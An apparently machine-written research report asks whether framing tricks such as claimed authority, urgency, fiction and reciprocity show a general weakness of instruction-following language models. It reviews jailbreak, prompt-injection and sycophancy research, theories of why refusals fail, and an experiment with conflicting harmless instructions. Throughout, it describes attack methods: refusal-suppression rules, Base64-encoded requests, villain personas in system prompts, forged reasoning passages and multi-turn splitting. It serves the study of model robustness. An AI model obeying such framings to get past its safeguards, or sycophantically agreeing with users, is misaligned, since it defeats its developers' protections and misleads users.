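# Does framing-based manipulation reveal a general weakness of instruction-following language models?

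## What framing means and what would make the weakness general

Framing-based manipulation means changing how an instruction is presented to a language model, without changing the task, to get the model to do what it otherwise would not. The effect appears even when the task is harmless. Suppose a user asks a chatbot, in one message, to summarise the benefits of renewable energy in bullet points only, and also to summarise them in a single paragraph with no bullet points. Models usually attempt both. If the user puts a short claim to be the system's administrator before the second request, a model becomes more likely to write the paragraph and ignore the request for bullet points, even though the second request itself has not changed. In *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) built 50 pairs of contradictory but harmless instructions to measure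 the influence of such added lines.

The content (or goal) of an instruction is what it asks to have done, however the user words it. Its framing is the context and manner of the request, such as claimed authority, urgency, a fictional setting or the suggestion that the task is routine. In the example, the content is a one-paragraph summary and the framing is the claim to be an administrator. Safety researchers care about the distinction because a model may decline a dangerous request and then comply once the user describes it as urgent, authorised, fictional or routine. Researchers disagree on whether such failures come from one property of models trained to follow instructions or from separate faults that happen to look alike.

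### How developers make a model follow instructions

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model on a very large body of text until it predicts the next token well. The pretrained model can continue text well but does not reliably follow instructions. Given a question, it may respond with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

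Instruction tuning changes that by training the model further on examples that pair an instruction with a good response. Training on human preferences usually follows. People compare two responses to the same instruction and pick the better one, and the developer uses their choices to make the model more likely to produce the preferred kind of response. Often a second model learns to predict the raters' choices and supplies the training signal in their place. Refusal training applies the same methods to requests that the developer wants the model to decline. If it goes too far, the model over-refuses, declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

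These stages train models to treat framing differently. Instruction tuning and preference training reward a model for taking framing into account, because a good response to ordinary instructions depends on context. A summary for a child should differ from one for a lawyer, and a user in a hurry wants a shorter answer. Refusal training requires that framing make no difference for certain requests. A model that ignored all framing would be safe from this kind of manipulation but would not be very useful.

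Three kinds of failure recur in research on this subject. They differ in who supplies the misleading text and what the model should have done.

A jailbreak is an attack by a user, whose input gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. The user is the victim here. The requested action may be ordinary, like forwarding a file, so refusal training offers little protection. The relevant safeguard is the instruction hierarchy, the intended order of priority among instructions from the developer, the user and outside material.

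Sycophancy needs no attacker at all. It is agreement with a user's stated view where the model would otherwise have answered differently and correctly.

Most experiments on jailbreaks and injections report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wants, as scored by a stated rule. A rater who counts any answer other than a refusal as a success will report a higher rate than one who requires the answer to be usable. The number of attempts also matters. An attack with a 10% chance of working on each attempt has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts. Two success rates are comparable only if the researchers used the same requests, scoring rule and number of attempts.

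### Where the idea of framing comes from

The term "framing" comes from the psychology of human choice. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave short classroom questionnaires to students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia. One problem described a disease outbreak that would probably kill 600 people and offered two programmes against it. One group of 152 respondents read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another 155 respondents read the same problem with the options described by deaths. They read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that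 all 600 would. Only 22% of them chose the first programme.

The two versions describe the same options, since 400 of the 600 people die if 200 live. In both, the gamble saves 200 people on average, as many as the sure option. Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people weigh risks. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, which the wording sets here, and each further life saved or lost adds less than the one before. If *v* is the value a person attaches to an outcome, then *v*(200) is more than a third of *v*(600), which favours the sure rescue. When the outcomes are described as losses, the same flattening makes 400 certain deaths feel worse than a two-in-three chance of 600, which favours the gamble.

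The effect has held up well, but at a smaller size. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) cites a pooled analysis of more than 40 studies modelled on the disease problem, in which people chose the sure option 63% of the time under gain wording and 41% under loss wording. This 22-point gap is less than half the original 50 points. The review also cites a survey of over 100,000 people in 49 countries that found an effect of the usual size.

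Writers on language models often illustrate framing with a different pair of phrases, "90% survival" and "10% mortality". *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to detect disguised jailbreaks, credits the pair to the 1981 paper, but it more likely comes from a medical study by McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues (1982). They asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. All three groups, including the physicians, found surgery more attractive when the figures gave the probability of living than when they gave the probability of dying.

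Researchers have since tested language models with gain and loss wordings. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) have a user ask about investing $8,000 of $20,000 in savings in a friend's startup, described as having either a 60% chance of a good financial outcome or a 40% chance of not having one. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, use problems closely related to the disease problem.

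These tests follow the psychology research closely, but their frames differ from those in a jailbreak. The disease problem changes how the options are described and keeps the question (which programme would you favour?) fixed, whereas a jailbreak frames the request by describing who is asking, why, and in what setting. A model could respond consistently under one kind of change and not the other, so a result about gain and loss wording is only indirect evidence about how it responds to claimed authority or fiction.

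### What framing leaves out

Three other methods of getting around a model's training should be kept separate from framing because they may succeed for different reasons.

An attacker who uses framing can put the full request in one message in plain language and change the story around it. Other attackers append a string of tokens, usually found by automated search, that reads as gibberish to a person but shifts the model's output. The string gives the model no reason to comply and no setting in which complying would make sense. Others encode the request in a cipher or translate it into a language that is rare in the training data. This preserves the content and possibly the tone, but refusal training may never have covered requests in that form. An attacker can also split a request over several turns, so that each message is innocuous alone and only the whole conversation adds up to something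 the model should decline. In that case, the model fails to keep track of where the conversation is going.

Small changes of format, such as the order of worked examples in a prompt, can also alter a model's performance. Geng and colleagues class these separately from socially meaningful cues. They also note that jailbreaks found in practice often combine an assigned role, a narrative and a change of format. When an attack mixes methods, its success rate doesn't measure how much the framing contributed.

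Some researchers define framing more narrowly. *FramingQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions with built-in assumptions, uses the term only for cases where the model reasons from a false presupposition in the question, and treats social pressure as something else. Under that definition, a claim to be an administrator would not count as framing. This report includes such claims because they are common in jailbreaks and injections, but the narrower definition suggests that the word may cover more than one process.

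The harder problem is that a frame can change what the user is asking for. In psychology, Kühberger separates equivalency framing, where two descriptions are logically the same, from emphasis framing, where each description highlights different considerations. For example, government help for the poor can be described as a humanitarian act or as a burden on the budget, and people can rationally respond differently to the two. Even in the disease problem, the two descriptions are not clearly equivalent. "200 people will be saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated, and Kühberger reports that the framing effect disappears when experimenters add the missing information. He also reviews an argument by the psychologists Sher and McKenzie that a speaker's choice of words conveys information. People tend to describe a thing by whichever property exceeds expectations, so a listener who hears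 "saved" can reasonably infer that 200 survivors is a good result.

This difficulty is sharper with instructions to a model. A user who asks for a scene in which a baker makes bread has not asked for a recipe, but the scene still provides one if it includes exact quantities and oven times. If it describes only flour on an apron and a warm kitchen, the model has carried out a different task. The same is true when a forbidden request is framed as fiction. The model may write only a harmless story, so researchers have to check whether the answer would serve the purpose of the original request before they count the manipulation as successful.

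Claimed authority also blurs the line between framing and substance. It leaves the task unchanged but changes the evidence about who is asking, and a true claim may be a good reason to comply. Any fault lies in giving weight to a claim that anybody could type. Farzam and colleagues model a prompt as a goal combined with a framing, but concede that the two cannot be fully independent because not every goal fits coherently into every frame.

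### Four senses of "general"

The claim that this weakness is general can mean four different things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Sense | Observation that would support it | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It appears in many models | The same frames shift behaviour in the same direction in models from different developers, of different sizes and with different training, by more than repeated runs of one prompt differ | An identifiable class of models holds steady, or the direction of the shift varies from model to model |
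| It appears in many attack families | Role-play, claimed authority, urgency and other families each raise the attack success rate above that of the plain request, on the same requests and under the same scoring rule | One or two families do all the work and the rest do no better than the plain request |
| It appears with harmless instructions | Frames change which of two acceptable instructions a model follows, or what it advises, when refusal is not at issue | Behaviour on harmless instructions stays put while refusals give way, which would locate the fault in refusal training |
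| One internal cause produces all of it | Altering one feature of the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) weakens the effect of every kind of frame and leaves other abilities intact | Each family calls for a different alteration, or removing the effect of one frame leaves the others at full strength |

Ten susceptible models are weaker evidence of a general weakness than ten independent observations would be, because developers train on overlapping collections of web text with similar methods, and sometimes on the outputs of one another's models. Comparing models that differ in a known respect is more informative. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), for example, sorts 20 models into conversational ones, whose risky choices depend on whether outcomes are worded as gains or losses, and reasoning ones, whose choices do not. Such a split is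 evidence against generality across models for the type of frame tested. To attribute the weakness to instruction-following in particular, researchers would also have to compare a model with its own version from before instruction tuning. If framing shifts the pretrained model's choices just as much, the susceptibility came from the text it learned from.

When an attack family (a group of attacks that work the same way) fails, the result is ambiguous. The model may never have had the weakness, or the developer may have since trained against the family's best-known examples. Geng and colleagues mention persuasion prompts from an earlier study that had stopped working on updated models by the time the researchers released the prompts. If a family fails in its published form but succeeds after light rewording, that suggests the developer trained against the published examples. Some families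 use methods other than framing, such as encoding. If those succeed about as often as framing does on the same requests, the weakness would be broader than framing, and a theory about authority or fiction would explain only part of it.

Models already carry out nearly every harmless instruction, so a frame has little room to raise compliance. Geng and colleagues therefore give models two conflicting instructions, which forces a choice that a frame can influence. Because the instructions are harmless, refusal training does not affect that choice. This makes the harmless test the best single way to tell a fault in instruction-following from a fault in refusals. The test must use the kinds of frames attackers use, however, and gain and loss wordings are a poor match for those.

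The claim of a single cause is the hardest to establish, and the human evidence suggests caution about inferring it from the other three. Framing effects in people are large on average and appear in almost every population tested, but attempts to find one underlying susceptibility have had little success. In *A reassessment of the Resistance to Framing scale*, Geiger, Vintr and Rachev (2022) gave 14 problems, each in a positive and a negative version, to 245 Bulgarian and 261 North American students. If susceptibility were one trait, students swayed on one problem would tend to be swayed on the others, but most correlations between problems were close to zero. The scale's reliability was poor, at 0.46 in one sample and 0.51 in the other, and the students as a group were not very susceptible, so Geiger and colleagues left open whether the scale measures one trait or two. In *Are all Framing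 Effects Created Equal?*, Thibodeau and Flusberg used a simpler test and found no relationship between participants' responses to the classic gain-loss task and their responses to a task that varied the metaphor, in either the United States or India.

*All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, 1998) proposed that different types of framing work through different mechanisms. Kühberger later went further, concluding that even the framing effect in the disease problem has no single source.

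Language models allow a better test for a common cause than questionnaires do. Researchers can change a model's activations directly and see whether its answer changes, while psychologists mostly have to infer the cause from correlations. The intervention matters because a difference in activations between a framed prompt and a plain one shows only that the model detects the frame, as any competent reader would. The difference may have no effect on whether the model complies.

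## Theories of why framing changes what a model does

Researchers have offered several explanations of why a model that refuses a request can comply when the request is framed differently. Some could be true together, but they differ on which frames should work and what a developer could do about it. Only some imply one general weakness.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Most later work starts from *Jailbroken*, by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), which attributes jailbreaks to two faults in how developers train models to refuse.

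One theory is that framing exploits competing objectives. Models are trained to predict text, follow instructions and refuse certain requests. These objectives usually agree, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict, for example by adding a harmless-looking rule that any refusal would break. The model then complies if prediction and instruction-following influence its response more than refusal training does.

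The other is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers many more kinds of text than refusal training does, so a model can understand a request written in a form it has never learned to refuse. The clearest case is Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits.

Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models of early 2023, using 32 harmful requests from the developers' own safety testing. They scored the replies by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success, however poor. To test competing objectives, they added rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal. GPT-4 then answered 8 of the 32 requests, and it answered none when they reversed the rules. When they told it to start its reply with an agreeable phrase, it answered 7, compared with 2 when the opening was a plain greeting. That difference is too small to support much of a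 conclusion. To test mismatched generalisation, they encoded the requests in Base64 and asked for encoded replies. GPT-4 answered 34% and Claude 38%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, answered 3%, mostly because it could not read the encoding.

The Base64 result is one reason they doubt that larger models will fix the problem. Each new capability may let a model understand requests in a form that refusal training missed. Scale would not remove the competition between objectives either, because the standard training objective penalises the tuned model for drifting from the pretrained one, so safety always trades off against something else.

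The two faults lead to different predictions about retraining. If refusal training never covered a frame, adding examples of that frame should stop it from working, while unfamiliar frames continue to work. If the objectives compete, a frame should remain partly effective after the developer trains against it, but lose that remaining effect when the attacker removes the conflicting instruction.

Role-play attacks partly test these theories. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play. The strongest role-play attack, which got answers to 75% of the requests from GPT-4, got none from Claude. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks Wei and colleagues tried still worked on Claude. That pattern fits mismatched generalisation, although they had used role-play as an example of competing objectives. Claude also refused a harmless request inside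 the same role-play. Training had not taught it to judge a request separately from the role-play framing, and the framing itself now triggered refusals.

The two labels are hard to tell apart for other frames too. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classes stated purposes such as research or education as competing objectives, because they strengthen the pull to be helpful. One could as easily argue that refusal training contained few requests with a stated purpose, which would fit the other label. The account is difficult to refute if it can explain either result by switching labels. A proper test would need an open model whose refusal data the researchers control. Wei and colleagues had no such access to GPT-4 or Claude and describe their confirmation as indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still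 treats the two explanations as a hypothesis.

### Framing as a change of weights

Farzam and colleagues turn the separation of goal and framing into a decision rule borrowed from expectancy-value theory. In this psychological theory, a person's attitude to something is a weighted sum of its good and bad features.

In their notation, a prompt X combines a goal G with a framing F, and the goal determines a task T. Some number k of considerations bear on the task, such as its usefulness to the user or its harm to others. The vector r gives the task's reward on each consideration, and the vector b gives its penalty where the content would break the developer's policy. The framing supplies a vector of weights, w(F), with one weight for each consideration. The model's score for the prompt is

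Π = w(F) · (r − b),

which means multiplying each weight by the matching net reward and adding the results. The model complies if Π is greater than U, a threshold it acquires in training, and otherwise refuses.

Suppose a hypothetical request involves two considerations, usefulness and harm, with r − b = (2, −3) and U = 0. A framing with weights (0.4, 0.6) gives 0.8 − 1.8 = −1.0, so the model refuses. Framing the same task with weights (0.7, 0.3) gives 1.4 − 0.9 = 0.5, so the model complies. If the weights sum to one, the model complies only when the weight on usefulness exceeds 0.6. Farzam and colleagues represent a plain request by setting every weight to one, which here gives 2 − 3 = −1 and a refusal.

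If weights cannot be negative, the rule predicts that framing will fail on requests that have nothing in their favour. For example, if r − b were (−1, −3), no framing could raise the score above zero. The rule otherwise constrains very little, because someone free to choose k could use ten considerations to reproduce any pattern of scores for 20 goals under 10 framings. To make the rule refutable, researchers would have to fix a small k beforehand and then predict the scores of new combinations of goals and framings.

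This weighted-sum model describes the effect, but it is not evidence that networks compute such a sum. Farzam and colleagues assume the sum to motivate a jailbreak detector. They found that goal and framing signals peak at different layers of a network, but many other mechanisms could produce the same separation.

### Safety across equivalent requests

*The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) sets a standard for safe models called strong structural safety generalisation. A system meets it if a safe response to one input guarantees a safe response to every other input with the same meaning.

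To make this testable, they pair inputs using a one-to-one link M between two sets, such as English requests and their Welsh translations. The link is structural if the two inputs in every pair have the same core meaning and are equally harmful. A system is M-link safe if, whenever it responds safely to one input in a pair, it also responds safely to the other.

The definition requires consistency, which is weaker than safety. A system that refuses everything satisfies it. So does a system that answers every harmful request, because the guarantee applies only when the system gives a safe response. Researchers therefore have to report the attack success rate and the over-refusal rate alongside consistency.

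Existing models are inconsistent in ways that average results can hide. Broomfield and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time on average when sent in a single message, and 24.1% when the same attacks were spread over several turns. But for Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only over several turns and 8.3% only in a single message, so half of them depended on which format was used.

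One explanation, a narrower version of mismatched generalisation, is that refusal training covers plain English text well and other structures badly. If this is right, translating an input into plain English before judging it should restore refusals. In a test of this on GPT-4o, the success rate of the two strongest image-based attacks fell from 44% to 6%. Failures that persisted in plain English would need another explanation.

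Many frames still work in plain English, but Broomfield and colleagues' definition excludes most of them. It leaves out attacks that rely on competing objectives, because these can greatly change the meaning of the input. Adding a profession to a request changes who is asking or why, while translating it into Welsh does not. People disagree about whether a request with an added profession is as harmful as the original.

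### Confusion over who is speaking

A different explanation comes from research on indirect prompt injection. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's message and any web page it reads as one sequence of tokens, with markers between the parts. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models identify the source of a passage by how it sounds rather than by its marker. On this account, a model follows a command on a web page because the command reads like something a user would type.

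Probes that read from a model's activations which role it assigns to a piece of text showed that the model assigned injected text the role it imitated. Attacks that planted forged passages in the style of the model's own reasoning succeeded 60% of the time against frontier models, while attacks without these passages almost never succeeded. The degree of role confusion measured by the probes predicted, before the model had produced a token, whether an attack would succeed.

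If this is right, an injection should succeed more often the more it resembles a trusted source, and a persuasive argument in the wrong style should have little effect. Marking each token's source should also help. *ASIDE* (2025) does this by rotating the numerical representations of data tokens, so that instructions and data have distinct representations starting at the first layer. Models with this change separated the two better, even without safety training.

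An older result does not fit the strongest version of the theory, because the label on the text mattered a great deal, at least for GPT-4. Wei and colleagues gave the model a villainous persona from a public jailbreak site. GPT-4 answered none of the 32 harmful requests when the persona was in the user's message, but 53% of them when it was in the system prompt, a field meant for the developer's instructions.

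Role confusion could also explain why claims of authority work, since they sound as if they come from a higher-ranking source. It explains less well why urgency or fictional framing works in a message that does come from the user.

### Social cues learned from human text

In an experiment with harmless conflicting instructions, Geng and colleagues found that 13 kinds of frame ranked in much the same order of effectiveness in all five models. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.84. Geng and colleagues suggest a broader cause, that models have absorbed the social habits of the people who wrote their training text. People respond to authority, urgency and the obligation to return a favour, and a model that learns from human writing may come to respond in the same way. The researchers add that this is not necessarily a flaw.

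On this view, the ranking should already appear in pretrained models and resemble the one found in people. The experiment does not settle either question. All five models had been through instruction tuning, which could produce a shared ranking by itself.

Two findings also fit human persuasion poorly. Direct commands to override everything else were among the most effective frames, but Geng and colleagues added that category themselves, as one unique to automated systems. Appeals to what others do, a standard technique in the literature on human influence, were among the least effective. Instruction tuning explains the effectiveness of direct commands more naturally than training on human text does, though Geng and colleagues do not commit to a mechanism.

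### When a frame is evidence

Calling a model's response to framing a weakness may be a mistake if that response is partly good judgement. A nurse who asks about the maximum dose of a painkiller should probably get a fuller answer than an anonymous user who gives no reason. A question about poisons is more worrying from someone who has just described a feud with a neighbour than from a crime novelist. In these cases the frame suggests how the user will probably use the answer, so the goal should not be a model that ignores framing entirely.

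The decision rule of Farzam and colleagues excludes this possibility by assuming that reward and penalty depend only on the task, and that a framing can change only the weight given to each. But if the user really is a nurse, the expected harm is lower, which should reduce the penalty b and leave the weights unchanged. Either change can turn a refusal into compliance, so an attack success rate does not show whether the model made a sound inference or was manipulated.

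The model usually cannot check the claim, and the value of an unchecked claim as evidence depends on who else makes it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1% of the people who ask a certain question mean harm. If 30% of the harmless users mention a relevant profession and only 3% of the harmful ones do, the claim lowers the chance of harm from 1% to about 0.1%, and a more open answer is reasonable. If word then spreads that the claim works and all the harmful users start making it, the same claim raises the chance of harm to about 3.3%. A model that learned the value of such claims from ordinary conversation would still treat them as evidence that the user is harmless.

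On this reasoning, a model is at fault when it gives a frame more weight than the evidence in it supports. Urgency reveals little about whether a user is honest. A fictional setting does not change what a working set of instructions could do outside the story. A web page that claims an administrator's authority provides almost no evidence of it, because the real administrator has other ways to give orders. A stated profession may be good evidence on a hospital's own system, where the hospital controls who can log in. Some risk of a false claim is tolerable for a question about doses, but not when misuse could kill many people. For such requests, responding the same way regardless of framing is still a sensible rule.

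To demonstrate a fault, researchers need either frames that carry no relevant information or a comparison between verified and unverified versions of the same claim. The harmless instructions used by Geng and colleagues nearly meet the first condition. A reminder of past favours is no reason to prefer a paragraph to bullet points, but a user who puts any appeal in front of one of two conflicting instructions gives some sign that it matters more.

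### Formal limits

Several groups have proved limits on what training or filtering can achieve. Each proof rests on assumptions that match framing only in part.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, also treat the prompt as evidence, in their case about what kind of text the model is continuing. They write the model's distribution over text, P, as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

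P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

Safety training makes the weight α small. A prompt can make it large again, because any text that is more likely under P₋ than under P₊ shifts the balance towards P₋. If each sentence favours P₋ by a factor of about eᵝ, the odds grow exponentially with the length of the prompt. Behaviour has a score from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good), and γ is a negative score that the bad component's average never exceeds. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt of

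(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any positive ε.

If α is one in a million, ε is 0.1 and β is 5 (the low end of the estimates for Meta's LLaMA models), the formula gives 3.5 sentences. Training that makes the bad component a thousand times rarer raises this only to 4.9, and the theorem still applies unless training removes the behaviour completely.

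The theorem assumes that the two components remain distinguishable however long the prompt grows, that the bad one stays bad whatever the prompt, and that every sentence has a true behaviour score. It covers only the next sentence the model produces. The prompt also has to come from P₋, which nobody can access directly, so Wolf and colleagues substituted a copy of Llama 2 13B chat that they had trained to behave badly. Text from the copy made the original model behave badly after about three sentences. They tested agreeableness and opposition to immigration, which are quite different from refusing dangerous requests. The result applies best to role-play, because a villain's lines resemble text from P₋, and less to a polite claim of authority.

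Wolf and colleagues found that β was about five times larger in the preference-trained model than in a pretrained one. They conjecture that preference training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to elicit. If so, safety training would be part of the cause of the weakness.

Other proofs concern defences outside the model. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a wrapper that rewrites each prompt before the model receives it. They proved, and checked by computer, that no wrapper can have all three of these properties:

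- it is continuous, meaning that similar prompts get similar rewrites;
- it leaves every safe prompt unchanged;
- it makes every output safe.

For example, if all prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1 and only those below 0.5 are safe, the wrapper leaves 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on unchanged. Because the wrapper is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, even though 0.5 is not safe.

The argument needs a space of prompts without gaps, but real prompts are separate strings of tokens, so Bhatt and colleagues interpolate between them. The guaranteed failure may be only borderline, like the prompt at 0.5. To show that clearly unsafe prompts get through, the researchers have to assume that harm rises steeply enough near the boundary. The theorem does not apply to training, to checks on the model's output or to a filter that simply blocks some prompts, since blocking is not continuous.

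In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some language models, no efficient filter that blocks prompts can tell harmful ones from innocent ones. Their construction hides the harmful instruction in a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic message that is quick to create but takes a long computation to open, which the model has time to do but the filter does not. The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, that the filter uses much less computation than the model, and that innocent prompts are varied enough for harmful ones to be hidden among them. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. They also prove a related result for filters on the output, including filters more powerful than the model, but it uses a standard of harm constructed for the proof.

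An instruction inside a puzzle is more like an encoded request than a framed one. A filter can read a framed request, but more computing power would not help it determine whether the user's stated purpose is true.

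## Experiments with harmless instructions

Experiments on requests that a model should refuse, such as the one in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), measure the combined effect of framing and refusal training. Developers rarely publish what that training covered, and they change it between versions. Using harmless instructions removes refusal training as a factor. Models follow nearly all such instructions however they are framed, so researchers give a model two that conflict and record which one it drops.

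### Two instructions and a prefix

Geng and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment of this kind. They chose 50 pairs of instructions that models readily follow when given one at a time, and avoided pairs in which one instruction is morally preferable. In some pairs, the instructions call for opposite arguments, for example that remote work raises or lowers a team's productivity. In others, they differ in the emphasis or format they call for.

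The framing comes in a prefix, a short phrase placed directly before one of the two instructions. There are 400 prefixes of 3 to 19 words, with an average of eight. The researchers drafted them with Claude Opus 4.6 and then rewrote them by hand. No prefix mentions a particular task, so each can go in front of any instruction. They fall into 13 strategies of about 30 prefixes each, under four broader mechanisms:

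- hierarchical: claimed status, endorsement by someone in authority, and direct commands to override everything else;
- social contract: reciprocity, rapport, consistency with past behaviour, and appeals to what others do;
- emotional: distress and urgency, guilt, and appeals to virtue;
- narrative: fictional role-play, hypotheticals, and a legitimate-sounding purpose.

Threats are missing because they often trigger refusals.

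One pair of instructions concerns a museum's night-time events. The first asks for a description that emphasises only their educational value, and the second asks for one that emphasises only their entertainment value. In the baseline, the model receives both in a single message without a prefix, and it usually covers both. The framed version adds a prefix to the second instruction, such as a claim to be the system's administrator. Another model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, classifies the answer as following only the first instruction, only the second, both, or neither. An answer that describes only the entertainment counts as compliance with the framed instruction. The researchers also run the pair in the opposite order, so that a model's general preference for writing about entertainment is not mistaken for an effect of the prefix.

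Any text in front of the second instruction might make it stand out, so as a control, Geng and colleagues replaced the prefix with nonsense of similar length (lorem ipsum). They used the difference in effect between a prefix and the nonsense to estimate how much the meaning of the words adds.

The experiments used five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Kimi-K2, two versions of Qwen3 and two Mistral models. Each model answered 40,000 prompts with a framing prefix (400 prefixes, each used with 50 pairs in two orders), but only 100 prompts with no added text.

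### What the prefixes changed

With nothing added, the models attempted both instructions in 75% to 97% of cases. The table gives the share of answers that followed only the second instruction, the one with the prefix.

| Model | No added text | Nonsense text | Framing prefix | Gain over nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 2.0% | 12.0% | 40.0% | 28.0 points (233%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.0% | 42.1% | 63.7% | 21.6 points (51%) |
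| Qwen3-Next-80B | 2.0% | 42.1% | 60.1% | 18.0 points (43%) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.0% | 21.3% | 44.3% | 23.0 points (108%) |
| Mistral-7B | 10.0% | 14.2% | 26.6% | 12.4 points (88%) |

Compliance with the framed instruction was 43% to 233% higher than with nonsense text. These relative figures exaggerate the differences between models because Kimi-K2 started from a much lower rate than the Qwen models. The absolute gain ranged from 12 to 28 percentage points.

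The nonsense text alone raised the rate in both Qwen models from 2% to 42%, about two-thirds of the full rise under framing prefixes. Without this control, the researchers would have overstated the effect of meaning in these models roughly threefold. The Qwen models sometimes turned the nonsense into a heading for part of the answer. Mistral-7B shifted in the opposite direction. With nonsense before the second instruction, it followed only the first in 58% of cases, up from 9%.

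The main effect of a framing prefix was that the models dropped the competing first instruction, so a higher score here does not mean that they became more willing to do the framed task. Counting answers that attempted both instructions, the five models on average attempted the first instruction in 96% of cases with no added text, 73% with nonsense text and 52% with a framing prefix. Attempts at the second instruction fell less, from 91% with no added text to about 76% with a framing prefix. Dropping the competing instruction would be a serious weakness if it were a developer's restriction, but in this experiment both instructions came from the user.

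### Which frames worked best

Reciprocity, claimed status and direct override commands were the most effective strategies overall. Hypotheticals and appeals to what others do were the least effective. Kimi-K2, for example, followed the framed instruction in 58% of cases with reciprocity prefixes and in 16% with hypotheticals.

The agreement between models is the study's strongest evidence for a shared tendency. The Kendall's W of 0.84 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.80 between the rankings of pairs of models, whereas unrelated rankings would give a W of about 0.2. Mistral-7B's ranking agrees least with the others, and without it W rises to 0.92. Geng and colleagues suggest that such a small model may be poor at picking up social cues. If so, its lower susceptibility would not be a sign of robustness.

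It is less certain what the similar results across models show. A direct override tells the model to make one task its sole focus, which means dropping the other task, so it changes the content of the request as well as its framing. A model that obeys it is doing what the user asked. Hypotheticals also change the content, but they weaken the request, since asking how the model would approach a task in theory is not quite asking it to do the task. In both Qwen models and Mistral-Small-24B, hypotheticals did worse than nonsense text.

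The wording that connects a prefix to its instruction may also matter. The published reciprocity example ends by asking for help now, whereas the example that appeals to what others do ends by asking whether the model can help. Part of the ranking could reflect how clearly each prefix marks the second instruction as the user's current request. Using nonsense text as a control cannot rule this out, because nonsense doesn't mark any instruction as current. A better control would be a plain, meaningful phrase with no social appeal, such as a statement that another task follows. Researchers could also keep the connecting words fixed and vary only the appeal.

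Wording matters within strategies. The ten most effective prefixes achieved 74% to 85% compliance with the framed instruction, while the ten least effective stayed below 11%. Averages over 30 prefixes are steadier than single examples, but a strategy's rank still depends partly on how its prefixes are worded.

### Limits of the design

Geng and colleagues always put the prefix before the second instruction. They chose this position after a pilot in which prefixes on the first instruction made much less difference. The variance in compliance was about one-ninth as large, and models still attempted both instructions in more than 60% of cases. The published effects therefore come from the position where prefixes had more influence.

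In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) show that position alone can strongly affect which instruction a model follows. They gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions for small software tasks, such as where to write a file, and moved the instructions around without changing their wording. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the answers that followed either one. When the instructions were in separate messages, that range fell to 23% to 63%. A framed second instruction in Geng and colleagues' experiment probably had to overcome a preference for the first, so position is unlikely to explain the gain. But a result from a single message may not hold for a system that reads instructions from several messages.

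Short, generic prefixes are also a poor test of fictional framing. A role-play jailbreak usually builds a scenario around the particular request, which an eight-word phrase cannot do. Geng and colleagues say their method probably underestimates narrative frames, so the low rank of hypotheticals does not conflict with the success of role-play elsewhere.

The choice of models also limits the result. The experiment tested only five models from three developers, and two pairs came from the same family. None was a leading closed model, and nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment on one.

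### Social cues against system and user roles

A developer who wants a rule to outrank the user's requests normally puts it in the system message. In *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026), the same four researchers and several others had earlier asked whether models respect that ranking, and whether social status has more influence. They combined 100 ordinary writing tasks with six pairs of conflicting requirements, such as writing in English or in French, or using at least ten sentences or fewer than five. Software could check all six.

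Six models, most of them from 2024, satisfied a requirement in 75% to 91% of cases when it was the only one given. When the system message stated one requirement and the user stated the opposite, they satisfied only the system's requirement in 10% to 46% of cases, averaged over several versions of the prompt. Adding to the system message that the model must always follow its requirement helped, but the best result on simple prompts, from GPT-4o, was only 64%.

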